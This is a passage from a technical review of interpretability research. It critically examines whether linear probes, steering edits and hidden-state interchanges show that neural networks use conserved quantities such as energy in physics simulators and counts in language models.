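The proof shows only that the map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps and tested them on held-out pairs. On a task like the one with Mary and John, these maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy even though the language models had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to 100 percent only once the model had finished training. Restricting the test to linear maps therefore keeps it informative, although *Parasite Features* shows that this doesn't rule out every spurious match.

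### When an edit changes nothing

A failed edit may have missed the place where the model uses the total. In GPT-2's task with the two names, Wu and colleagues' exchanges succeeded in about 11 percent of cases just before one layer and 69 percent just after it. Exchanges at earlier tokens had almost no effect. Exchanging the output of any single attention head in that layer also did nothing, because the information was spread across several heads. Similarly, the edits to a running count left the answer unchanged when made at the last token but sometimes changed it when made at earlier ones.

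Changing the hidden state at the right place can still have little or no effect if the model stores the same information elsewhere. Suppose two positions both encode a total of 24 and the researcher changes one of them to 30. If later layers average the two, the model will predict 9 units in C. If they use only the unedited copy, it will still predict 6. In the movie review that Tanyel and Ayvaz used, two words express the sentiment. Exchanging the hidden state at only one of those words in an early layer moved the answer about half as far as exchanging the whole layer.

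Later layers can also compensate for what an edit removes. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence of backup components that are normally inactive but take over when another component fails. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that such compensation would weaken its conclusion from the erased carry. To prevent later layers from restoring a property, *LEACE* applies its formula to every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Editing every layer also increases the risk of general damage, so the random control has to cover every layer too.

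A simple edit can also fail because of how the model encodes the number. If the model represents the total as an angle on a circle, no single vector adds 6 to every total. For example, adding (−1, 1) to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), a quarter turn, but adding it again gives (−1, 2), which isn't on the circle. An interchange that includes both coordinates avoids this problem because it copies a position that occurs in the donor's hidden state.

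One way to find the right place to edit is to first exchange the hidden states at every position of one layer between two inputs of the same length. This always makes the model produce the other input's output, because later layers receive nothing else that differs. The researcher can then exchange fewer positions to see where the effect disappears. A failed edit to the total is much more informative when exchanging the whole hidden state at the same positions succeeds.

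### A positive result from game simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, steered IRIS, a network that predicts the next frames of a video game. IRIS divides each frame into 16 tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer. Zhang also probed DIAMOND, which generates frames by gradually removing noise. In the game Breakout, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position reached an R squared of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, while probes on raw pixels or on a random model did worse than guessing the mean. Probes decoded the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but could also decode them from raw pixels.

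Zhang added multiples of a probe's direction to the hidden states in a middle layer of IRIS and measured how much the predicted token probabilities changed. The correlation between the size of the edit and the size of the change was about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this to confirm that IRIS uses the decoded positions.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. Zhang measured the change as a KL divergence, which for small edits grows roughly with the square of the edit's size in almost any direction that affects the output. A number and its square have a correlation of about 0.97 over evenly spaced values starting at zero, so a random direction might have given the same result. Zhang reports no control with random directions. At the largest edit, the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball's, which suggests that IRIS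 is more sensitive to the paddle's direction. The edit would show that IRIS uses the ball's position only if the ball in the predicted frame moved in the direction and by the distance that the edit specified, while the paddle and the score stayed the same.

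## Energy and other conserved quantities in physics-prediction models

Researchers have also probed networks that predict physical systems such as planets, pendulums and gases. These networks take in positions, velocities or a grid of gas pressures and output the same quantities one time step later. They are not language models, so finding energy in one is not evidence that a language model represents, for example, the stock in three warehouses. But physicists know exactly what many of these systems conserve and can calculate it at every step. This makes it easier to see what a probe or an edit can prove, and the same reasoning applies to language models.

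### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

As a planet orbits a star, its speed v and its distance r from the star change, but its energy per unit of mass, ½v² − GM/r, stays constant, where M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The force on the planet is not conserved. It is proportional to mM/r², where m is the planet's mass, so it grows as the planet approaches the star.

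The main dispute about networks trained on orbits concerns the force on the planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, that predicted the planets' next positions with an R squared above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it (continued training its weights) to output the force on a planet, using labels for 1 percent of the points on orbits from our own solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the other points.

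They also fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then used symbolic regression to search automatically for a formula that described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Symbolic regression did find the correct law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The labels were therefore sufficient for a learner that starts with the right variables, but such a learner has a much easier task than adapting 109 million weights.

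The researchers chose fine-tuning because a probe may decode several descriptions of the state from the same network, and probing does not show which one the network uses. But fine-tuning tests how a network learns a new task, so poor results do not show that its original hidden states lacked information about the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the input format. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate vector for each bin, so nothing told it that neighbouring bins were close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R squared of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on plain numbers instead, and varied how many past positions the network could attend to. These were the best probe scores at any layer, in R squared:

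| Positions available | Force | Constants of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The constants were the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the star. All are conserved, and the longer half-axis, a, determines the energy, which is −GM/(2a). Liu and colleagues conclude that a network fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler did, when its context is long, and computes forces, as Newton did, when its context is short.

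Their explanation implies that representing something conserved would help a network make predictions. The ellipse never changes, so every past position helps to estimate it, and the estimate is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from the last two positions. Longer contexts did give more accurate predictions.

However, the evidence comes only from probes. Two exact positions a known time apart generally determine both the force and the ellipse when the star's mass is fixed, as it was here. The scores for the two-position network therefore differ because of the format of its hidden states, not because it lacked information about the ellipse. The high score for force also has a partly trivial explanation. For a short time step Δt, the force per unit of mass is roughly

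(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

The force on the planet is approximately a weighted sum of two input positions and the correct output position, so a linear probe that can decode all three can also approximate the force. The approximation is poor near the star, where the planet turns sharply within one step, so it probably doesn't explain the probe's whole score.

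### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They instead propose PhyIP, a linear probe on the frozen network that uses the same weights at every time step to predict the quantity's value at the next step. They train the probe on systems like those the network was trained on and test it on systems with different physical parameters.

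They repeated the orbit experiment using 50 test sets and a transformer of the same size. The table gives each method's average percentage error in the force and the correlation between predicted and true values.

| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the raw positions | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Fixed linear probe | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| MLP probe | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 12.1% | 0.96 |
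| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning changed the weights of the deeper layers by about 10 percent. The similarity between the hidden states there and the original ones fell below 0.2, where 1 means the same geometry. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues attribute these changes to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of our sun, so training did not require the network to preserve its general knowledge of orbits.

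This is good evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can hide information that was decodable before. It explains the poor force predictions for our solar system better than it explains the strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on about 9,000 two-body systems whose stars had between half and five times the sun's mass.

The probe's results are weaker than they look. Internò and colleagues chose the layer to probe by its score on the same 50 test sets, which inflates the result. They also did not compare the trained network with an untrained one. In our solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its error was about 70 percent for Uranus.

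They report that symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the probe's output. Their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that they call noise, but the masses don't multiply 1/r² as they do in Newton's law. The simplest formula on their list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), rises from 0.46 at a distance of 1 to 0.79 at a distance of 10, while the true force falls to a hundredth of its initial value. So although the probe predicts forces fairly well, it doesn't show that the network represents the law.

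Both findings may be right, because the experiments test different things. A linear probe can recover force from a network that does not use that information when it learns a new task. Neither experiment tests whether the original network uses force to predict the next position.

### What the error bound says about a conserved quantity

Internò and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a linear probe to work. They assume that the network predicts the next state by adding an update to the current one, and that this update is a function of the hidden state h. Let Δs be the change in a physical quantity s from one step to the next. The best fixed probe W should then satisfy

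E|Wh − Δs|² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴).

The left side is the probe's average squared error, and ε on the right is the network's squared error in predicting the next state. The constant C₁ depends on how steeply s changes with the state, since the same error in position changes s more when s is steep.

The next term is the error from using one set of weights for every state. K measures how quickly the slope of s changes between states, and Var(x) measures how widely the states are spread. Momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, so its slope is the same everywhere, K is 0, and the term disappears. For energy or force, the probe has to use an average slope that may be wrong in any particular state. C₂ depends on how far the state moves in one step. The last term is the error from treating the change within one step as a straight line, and it shrinks with the fourth power of the time step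 Δt.

This bound is uninformative for a conserved quantity. If s never changes, Δs is 0, and a probe whose weights are all zero predicts it without error on any network. For the mass on a spring, the energy x² + v² has gradient (2x, 2v), which averages to zero if opposite states are equally common, so the probe in the derivation always outputs 0. That is the correct change in energy, but it does not indicate how much energy the system has. The experiments instead target the value of s at the next step, which the bound does not cover.

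The argument has two more problems. The derivation assumes that a linear approximation to the network's output stage is about as accurate as the network itself, which is close to assuming that the hidden state has a linear format. Internò and colleagues also conclude that the probe must fail on a network that predicts badly, but this does not follow, because an upper limit on the error guarantees only that the probe works when the right side of the inequality is small.

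### Internal energy that the simulations do not conserve

They then applied the probe to networks that predict gas flows, using three simulations from The Well, a collection published by the research group Polymathic AI. The simulations model a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas, the outer part of a red supergiant star, and a supernova explosion. To estimate the gas's total internal energy, meaning its heat, the probe applied the same linear formula to the hidden state at every grid point and added up the results.

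Internò and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the networks had learned that this total is conserved. It isn't conserved in any of the three simulations. The equations in Polymathic AI's *Turbulent Radiative Layer* include a cooling term that steadily removes energy, and gas can cross the upper and lower boundaries. A red supergiant radiates energy into space, and its gas turns heat into motion as it expands. For the supernova, Polymathic AI warns in *Supernova Explosion in a Turbulent Interstellar Medium in Galaxies* that thermal energy and momentum are "not necessarily conserved", because the gas heats, cools and accelerates.

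If the target quantity changes over time, a probe can't succeed just by reading a copy of its initial value. However, decoding a changing quantity can't show that the network represents a conservation law.

| Simulation | Error of the fixed probe | Error of the raw-input baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Radiative layer | 36.9% | 58.5% |
| Red supergiant | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Supernova | 140.4% | 142.1% |

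The baseline makes the probe look better than it is. In the radiative layer, the internal energy at each point is exactly 1.5 times the pressure, which is one of the network's inputs. A linear formula could compute the current total energy perfectly by adding up the pressures. The baseline fails because it fits a separate weight to each field at each point. Internò and colleagues describe a grid of 128 by 128 points, so with four fields the baseline must learn 65,536 weights from nine simulation runs. If it had the same form as the probe, it would need only four weights and a constant. It should then beat the probe easily, provided the total energy changes little from one step to the next.

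The formulas don't reveal much either. Symbolic regression summarised the probe's output for the radiative layer as 1.48 times the pressure. This is close to the correct 1.5, but the formula defines internal energy for this gas and doesn't describe how the gas changes. For the supergiant, the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is the pressure, ρ the density and v the gas's speed towards or away from the star's centre. The second term has the right physical units, and Internò and colleagues interpret it as a correction for kinetic energy. But internal energy excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion, so the term more likely reflects a correlation between heat and convection.

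The supernova is Internò and colleagues' main evidence that fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The networks predicted the explosion poorly and the probe failed, but fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18.3 percent. The researchers conclude that the network learned the answer during fine-tuning, which is plausible. They attribute the difficulty partly to a complicated nuclear equation of state. But Polymathic AI describes the gas as ideal, which means its energy is again 1.5 times the pressure, so the probe failed to recover a simple sum of the network's inputs.

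Energy can also be harder to decode from a network that predicts better. On the supergiant, two Fourier neural operator networks had prediction errors of 0.05 and 0.04, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary U-Net, a network that compresses the grid and then expands it again. Yet the probe's errors were 95.1 and 92.5 percent on the Fourier networks, compared with 25.6 percent on the U-Net.

The claim that the probe works under new physical conditions is doubtful too. Internò and colleagues report tests on nine unseen cooling rates in the radiative layer, but Polymathic AI lists only nine rates in the whole dataset, with ten runs of each. The networks trained on 72 of these 90 runs, so the test runs were probably new random starts at cooling rates already in the training data.

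### Energy that is decodable but seems to have no effect

Liao and Cao do study quantities that are conserved, and they test for use with interchanges. They exchange the hidden state's value along the direction of a linear probe for the conserved quantity Q, and let the network complete one prediction. Let ΔQ be the donor's value of Q minus the original value, and let Δy be the resulting change in some number computed from the output. The transfer correlation is

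τ = corr(Δy, ΔQ),

taken over many pairs of states. It is 1 if the output changes in exact proportion to the difference in Q, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

Their main example is a small network that predicts the next angle θ and angular velocity ω of a frictionless pendulum from the current ones. The energy is ½ω² − g cos θ, where g is the strength of gravity. A linear probe decoded it with an R squared of 1.00, but τ was −0.01 when Liao and Cao measured the predicted next state. They then trained a small extra network, called a head, to predict the pendulum's turning point from the same frozen hidden states. The energy determines how high the pendulum swings, and τ for this head was 0.97. They found a similar contrast in other systems:

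| System and quantity | R squared | τ, next state | τ, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Orbit-like motion, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planetary orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy of a fluid | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Poseidon-B is a network with 158 million parameters that another group trained to predict fluid flows, so the contrast isn't limited to tiny networks that Liao and Cao built. The fluid's kinetic energy is only approximately conserved.

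They conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses a conserved quantity. But only the head was trained on a new objective, not the original pendulum network, and the head learned to produce an answer that depends on energy. Suppose the head is linear and predicts the energy itself, with the same weights w as the probe. The interchange then changes its output by exactly w·h_donor − w·h, the difference between the two probe readings. If the probe is accurate, this difference is almost equal to ΔQ, so τ must be close to 1. A high τ for the head is therefore another sign that the energy is decodable, but it does not show that the original network uses energy.

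The wave system, which the table omits, gives better evidence that the training objective matters, because Liao and Cao trained a separate network for each objective. A linear probe for energy reached an R squared of 0.99 on the network trained to output an energy-related target, compared with 0.13 on the network trained to predict the next state. This supports the more modest claim that the objective affects what a linear probe can decode.

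### How a network could use energy and still score zero

The near-zero values of τ are also weaker evidence than they seem. Liao and Cao measured the next state through one output coordinate that is sensitive to the conserved quantity. Suppose this coordinate is angular velocity for the pendulum, which is positive in one direction and negative in the other. More energy means a higher speed, so it should raise the velocity of a pendulum swinging in the positive direction and lower that of one swinging in the negative direction.

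Imagine a network that stores only the energy and the direction of motion, and computes the velocity from them. At the lowest point of the swing, with energy measured from there, the energy is ½ω². Exchanging energies of 2 and 4.5 has these effects:

| Original velocity | Donor's energy | ΔQ | New velocity | Δy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| −2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2.5 | 2 | −1 |
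| −3 | 2 | −2.5 | −2 | 1 |

This network depends entirely on energy, but the positive and negative changes cancel, so τ is exactly 0. A better test would calculate the energy of the predicted next state and check whether it moves to the donor's value.

τ may also be low because the hidden state contains other copies of the energy. In pendulum networks with a head for an energy-related target, τ rose from 0.36 to 0.70 as the hidden layer grew from 4 to 16 units, then fell to 0.19 at 64 units, although R squared stayed at 0.98. Liao and Cao attribute the fall to redundancy, since editing one direction leaves the other copies in place, so they treat their positive values of τ as lower limits. The same reasoning applies to the values near zero. Liao and Cao partly address this by exchanging up to 16 dimensions at once, which still affected the next state no more than random edits did. However,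 this test measured a signed slope, so it has the same cancellation problem. In Poseidon-B, a U-Net, editing the narrowest layer also does not change any information that bypasses that layer through direct connections.

### Linear totals and an impossible correlation

Liao and Cao propose a rule for when an edit will affect the next state. If the conserved quantity is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, they call it entangled, and the edit changes the outputs for purely algebraic reasons. If the quantity is a nonlinear function of the outputs with no linear trend, they expect τ to be about 0. The example with the two swing directions suggests that this second part of the rule may describe the measurement more than the network.

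The paper's main example of an entangled quantity is the total momentum of two masses joined by a spring, which is a weighted sum of the velocities the network predicts. The paper reports a τ of −1.02, which is impossible because a correlation can't be lower than −1. The appendix repeats −1.02 in its results table but gives −0.69 for the same system in a later paragraph. The −1.02 may be a slope printed as a correlation. It is unclear from either number why giving the network a donor's higher momentum should lower the output.

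Liao and Cao also trained a head to output asinh(P), a nonlinear function that rises with the momentum P, and τ became 0.60. They call this their cleanest control because they think it changes only the algebra of the output, but it also changes the task. The network originally predicted positions and velocities, while the head predicts a function of momentum alone, so a positive τ is unsurprising.

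Poseidon-B gives some independent support for the rule. The fluid's total velocity in one direction is a linear quantity, and exchanging it at the narrowest layer had almost no effect on the prediction. At a layer near the output, τ rose to 0.36, and the effect was about seven times that of a random direction. For kinetic energy, τ at the same layer was −0.04.

The linear case matters most for the warehouses, where any edit that raises the total also raises the reading for at least one stock level. If a model then predicts higher stock levels, the same algebraic effect may be the cause, so the prediction would not show that the model uses a separate total.

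### Twelve models in two groups

Liao and Cao also tested whether τ predicts which models fail on unfamiliar data. They used twelve models trained on a task with a shortcut, a cue that works in training but not in the new data. A linear probe decoded the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R squared of 1.00. For each model, they calculated the deployment gap, τ for the quantity-related readout minus τ for the next state. This gap had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on the new data.

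Six of the twelve models had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, and the other six had a gap of about 0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Any measure that separates two such compact groups will have a correlation with accuracy close to 1, so this is more like one comparison than twelve. Liao and Cao do not describe the task in enough detail to tell what else differed between the groups. The result does show that a model with a perfect probe score can succeed completely or fail severely. Showing that the gap predicts accuracy would require models that rely on the shortcut to varying degrees.

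### When a network would need the energy

A more basic reason to expect no effect is that the pendulum network can predict the next state without using energy. The current angle and angular velocity determine the next ones, and energy is a function of the same two numbers, so it adds no information. Liao and Cao acknowledge this and call next-state prediction from the full state the worst case for finding a conserved quantity in use. They also tested networks that receive a series of past states, and τ was again close to 0. But a series that reveals both the angle and its rate of change still determines the full state, so energy remains redundant.

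The warehouse total is just as redundant during ordinary transfers, so a failed edit there is weak evidence about whether the model would use the total in the story where staff rearrange the stock overnight.

An equivalent test could be run on the pendulum. The network would receive the angle and angular velocity once, then, after a frictionless gap of unknown and widely varying length, receive only the new angle and predict the speed. Because the gap's length is unknown, the earlier state helps mainly through its energy. If the energy before the gap was 2 and the pendulum is now at its lowest point, the speed must be 2. Replacing that energy with a donor's value of 4.5 before the gap should change the prediction to 3. Speed has no sign, so the changes could not cancel. A failed edit would therefore be much stronger evidence that the network does not use the energy the probe decodes.

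## Counts, totals and energy in language models

A language model can also predict a physical system if the prompt lists the system's past positions as numbers, so researchers can look for a truly conserved quantity in a model trained on ordinary text. Most work on aggregate quantities in language models instead examines counts, which accumulate by one with each item. Some studies use a number that is merely constant, such as how many times the letter p occurs in "apple".

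### Energy in a list of positions

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Qwen3-14B to predict the positions of three masses joined in a row by two springs. The system has no friction, so its total energy is conserved while its kinetic and potential energy rise and fall. The prompt described the task and listed the positions at 32 to 512 past time steps, and the model had to continue the list for 32 more. At each new step, the researchers filled in the true positions of two masses and the model predicted the third. Its predictions improved as the history got longer.

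The researchers recorded the hidden state just before each forecast, correlated each of its 5,120 entries with the energy, and reported the strongest correlations in each layer. Total energy correlated substantially with some entries in every layer, while random numbers of the same scale did not. Correlations with kinetic and potential energy were highest in the middle layers. They were also higher for successful forecasts than for failed ones, in which the model mostly repeated nearly the same number.

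The original version of the study, from August 2025, also covered coupled pendulums and relied on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features out of a large set, in this case 10,240. The researchers correlated each feature with the energy. In the revised version, they mainly use the raw hidden states, because an autoencoder never rebuilds them perfectly and a small error can change a predicted digit. They report that the autoencoder features had no notable advantage.

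The comparison with random numbers may be too easy to pass. The researchers analysed 20 successful forecasts of 32 steps each, which gives 640 hidden states but only 20 different total energies. If they drew a new random number for every step, the best of 5,120 unrelated entries would typically reach a correlation of about 0.15. If they drew one number for each forecast, since energy is constant within a forecast, the best entry could reach about 0.75 by chance, provided the entries were independent and also constant within a forecast. Real entries vary from step to step, so the chance level for energy is probably between 0.15 and 0.75.

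A more serious problem is that the listed positions do not determine the total energy. Song and colleagues rescale each mass's positions by their own range before writing them into the prompt. If all three masses swung twice as far and moved twice as fast, the energy would quadruple, but the listed positions would be the same. The correlation with total energy must therefore come from something related to it, such as the oscillation frequency, which depends on the masses and the stiffness of the springs. The results for kinetic and potential energy are more credible because a model could infer their rise and fall from the rescaled positions, but neither quantity is conserved.

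Song and colleagues multiplied each entry of the hidden states by the gradient of the predicted digits' log-probability, which estimates how much the prediction depends on that entry. They did not edit the hidden states because, they argued, it is unclear how to build a steering direction for a continuous physical quantity. In the middle layers, entries that correlated more strongly with energy also tended to matter more for successful forecasts. Position generally showed no such trend. The energy result shows that the entries affect the digits, but they may also encode the phase of the oscillation. An interchange between two simulated systems would be a better test, and it does not require a predefined direction for energy.

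### Counting identical items

The most thorough study of an accumulating quantity is Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. Each item adds one to the count, and the total does not appear in the prompt.

A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it usually fails to give the exact count. Among 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a stretch of only about a tenth of the model's capacity. The median capacity rose 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. Capacity also depends on the symbols. One model counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section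 signs.

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with written reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that a model cannot connect a written subtotal to a particular item when all the items look the same. The entries in the log of a warehouse episode differ, so these limits probably don't apply to it.

Dai and Fan then fitted linear probes to the hidden states of six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and tested them on counts absent from the training data. At the last token of the prompt, R squared was between 0.94 and 0.999 at all four depths they examined. When its output was rounded to a whole number, the best probe in each model gave the exact count 69 to 96 percent of the time.

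These scores could reflect length rather than count. In a row of identical items the two are the same, so a baseline using only the length would score perfectly. To separate them, Dai and Fan mixed the target item with other items and varied the count and the total length independently. New probes recovered the count with an R squared of 0.70 to 0.99, along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for length, so the hidden states contained a count separate from the length. The models' own answers were right only 10 to 48 percent of the time. The probes that had worked on identical items failed on the mixed rows, so they may have relied on length.

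Another way to separate count from position is to let the count fall as well as rise. Zhang and Li did this with small transformers trained for the purpose, and a single probe recovered the net count at nine positions. An equally simple probe recovered the count divided by the number of steps so far. Because both quantities can be recovered, the probe results cannot establish which one the network uses in its computation.

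### Why editing the last token was misleading

Setting the count to other values at the last token left the models' answers unchanged almost everywhere. The size of the edits does not explain this, because in one model's last layer, changing the probe's reading by 20 items moved the hidden state by 57 percent of the distance between real states for the two counts. These results alone would suggest that the count was a by-product with no role in the answer.

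Exchanging hidden states between prompts helps explain the result. Replacing the entire state at the last token had little effect in early layers, because later layers could still compute the answer from other positions. In the last layer, replacing it always made the model output the first token of the other prompt's answer. This worked just as well when Dai and Fan reset the probe's reading to its original value, and changing the reading alone never transferred the answer. By that layer, the answer lies mostly in the directions that the output layer converts into number tokens. The models use the same directions when they copy a number from the prompt, so they are not specific to counting.

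In the next experiment, Dai and Fan edited the count at the items themselves, in the middle of the network. For every item from a chosen point onwards, they took the part of the hidden state that varies with the count and replaced it with its typical value for a count up to eight higher or lower. If the model took its answer entirely from these states, shifting their count by one would shift the answer by one. The table gives the actual shift at the most responsive layer of each model, along with two controls.

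| Model | Layer | Count edited at the items | Random direction | Count edited at the last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

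In Gemma-4-26B, raising the count by eight at the item tokens raised the answer by about four, while the same edit at the last token had no effect. In three models, the count therefore influences the answer, but from positions that the original edit did not touch. The other three models hardly responded. They may not use the count in this form, or they may use it in a layer between the four that Dai and Fan tested.

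However, the edit replaced several directions at once, and these accounted for between 64 and 99.9 percent of the variation among the item states. An edited tenth item would have resembled the eighteenth in nearly every respect, including its place in the row. The result shows that the model uses something that grows with each item, but this may not be the single direction that the probe found.

A failed edit can also mean that the probe's direction is wrong for steering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes decode the carries in arithmetic problems, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. Without editing other positions or swapping whole hidden states, it is unclear whether steering failed because of the direction or the location.

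### New items add to a transplanted count

If a model keeps a running count, changing that count partway through a row of items should change every later count. Dai and Fan tested this by copying the hidden states of the last few items from a donor row into another row. Suppose the original row has 20 items, the donor has 30, and five new items follow the edit. The model should answer 35 if it continues from the copied states and 25 if it recounts the visible text.

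In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the states of the last eight items with those from a donor, from layer 8 upwards, produced exactly the count predicted from the donor in 10 of 13 held-out cases. The count was within one of the prediction in 12 of the 13. Transplanting only one, two or four items had no effect, nor did starting at layer 9 or later. The edit produced the exact predicted count in 9 of 20 cases in Gemma-4-26B, with a window of 12 items, and in 7 of 18 cases in gpt-oss-120b.

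The controls for gpt-oss-20b rule out several simple explanations. Writing a row's own states back into it changed none of the 13 answers. Using donors with the same count but different padding, which put the items at different positions in the prompt, changed none of the eight answers. When the researchers took the eight states from the middle of the donor row instead of its end, the model continued from the count at that earlier point.

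This is much better evidence of tracking than a high probe score, because the model adds new items to a count that the visible text contradicts. But the count only accumulates, and every item changes it in the same way. A model could have learned to number the items in a list without being able to keep a total that events change by different amounts.

Dai and Fan also tried the transplant on a task about objects that swap places, using Gemma-4-26B. The donor history had a different first swap, but the line describing the second swap was identical, and the researchers copied only that line's hidden states. With three objects, the model gave the location from the donor's history in 81 of 144 answers, compared with 23 of 144 when the researchers wrote the original states back. The model still reported the first swap correctly every time. So in this model the states at the latest event contain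 some information about the current arrangement, whereas in the boxes task probes found no consistent record of the global state.

With written reasoning switched on, the model went back through the text, applied both swaps and placed the object correctly in 38 of the 39 cases in which the transplant had previously changed its answer. Editing a hidden state may therefore have no effect on an agent that can reread its log, even if the model would use that state when answering immediately.

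### What remains beyond the limit

Dai and Fan fitted their probes on counts within each model's capacity and applied them to longer rows. In the earliest layer tested, the probes' estimates kept rising in all six models, but too slowly. Just past capacity, they rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per additional item in five models and by only 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. In the last layer, the estimates fell as the true count rose. No probe gave the exact count more than 11 percent of the time there, and shifting the count at the items changed the answer by at most 0.1 per item.

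They describe this as a collapse in which the early layers still encode approximate size, but the later layers no longer convert it into an answer. Part of the collapse may come from the probes, which could misread larger counts if the number format changes, as it does at 100 in GPT-J. Fitting new probes to the longer rows would show whether the exact count is gone or has moved to other directions. The edits beyond the limit may have failed for the same reason if they used directions found below it.

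### Counts that late layers are supposed to suppress

Two other studies from 2026 conclude that models have the right count and then lose it in their last layers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times a word occurs in a list. When the list was "apple" repeated ten times, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8. But a linear probe at the last token recovered the count with an R squared above 0.99 in every layer after the input vectors.

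Venkatesh fitted each probe to only 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 words. The prompts were otherwise identical, so anything in the hidden state that changes steadily with list length would predict the count. The probe was bound to fail on the input vectors, as it did, because the last token was the same in every prompt. The scores therefore do not establish that the model had counted the words.

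Venkatesh applied the model's output layer to earlier hidden states to find where the wrong answer came from. In layer 14 of 16, the leading answer changed from 12 to 8 after the MLP. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites the correct count, but the leading answer before layer 14 was 12 for every list tested, from 7 words to 15, so the MLP usually replaced one wrong number with another. Setting the MLP's output to zero gave a wrong answer for all six lists on which this was tried, including the eight-word list, which the unmodified model had counted correctly.

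The larger Llama-3.2-3B provides better support. Its usual wrong answer was 14, and the MLP responsible was in layer 26. When Venkatesh replaced that MLP's output with its average on lists of distinct words, the model answered 11, 11 and 13 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words. These answers roughly follow the true count, so the model had some usable information about it. Separating the words with commas restored the right answer for ten words.

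In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word. This number is constant because the word never changes, so a model that gets it right has not tracked anything over time. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Linear probes at the last token of the word were more than 80 percent accurate in most layers. In the one model for which the researchers compared token positions, probe accuracy at the last token of the prompt stayed below 80 percent.

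The researchers omitted control tasks with random labels because no word appeared in both the training and the test data. This separation prevents the probes from memorising words, but it doesn't exclude surface cues. For example, a word with three e's tends to be longer than a word with one, so the probes should at least beat a baseline that uses the word's length.

Datta and colleagues also measured how each late component changed the probability of the correct answer relative to the answer the model gave. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened the gap between the two by about 9 percentage points, and its MLP widened it by another 8. However, they included only prompts that the model got wrong, and this model nearly always answers 1. Any component that favours 1 would appear to suppress the correct answer when it is 2 or 3 but to help when it is 1. The measurements are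 therefore as consistent with a general preference for answering 1 as with a mechanism that removes a correct count. Measuring the same components on prompts that the model answers correctly would help to distinguish the two.

### Gains, losses and transfers

Tasks with transfers come closer to a conserved total. The test by Hou and colleagues gives three people some points, lists several changes and asks for one person's final score. One of their prompts contains these events:

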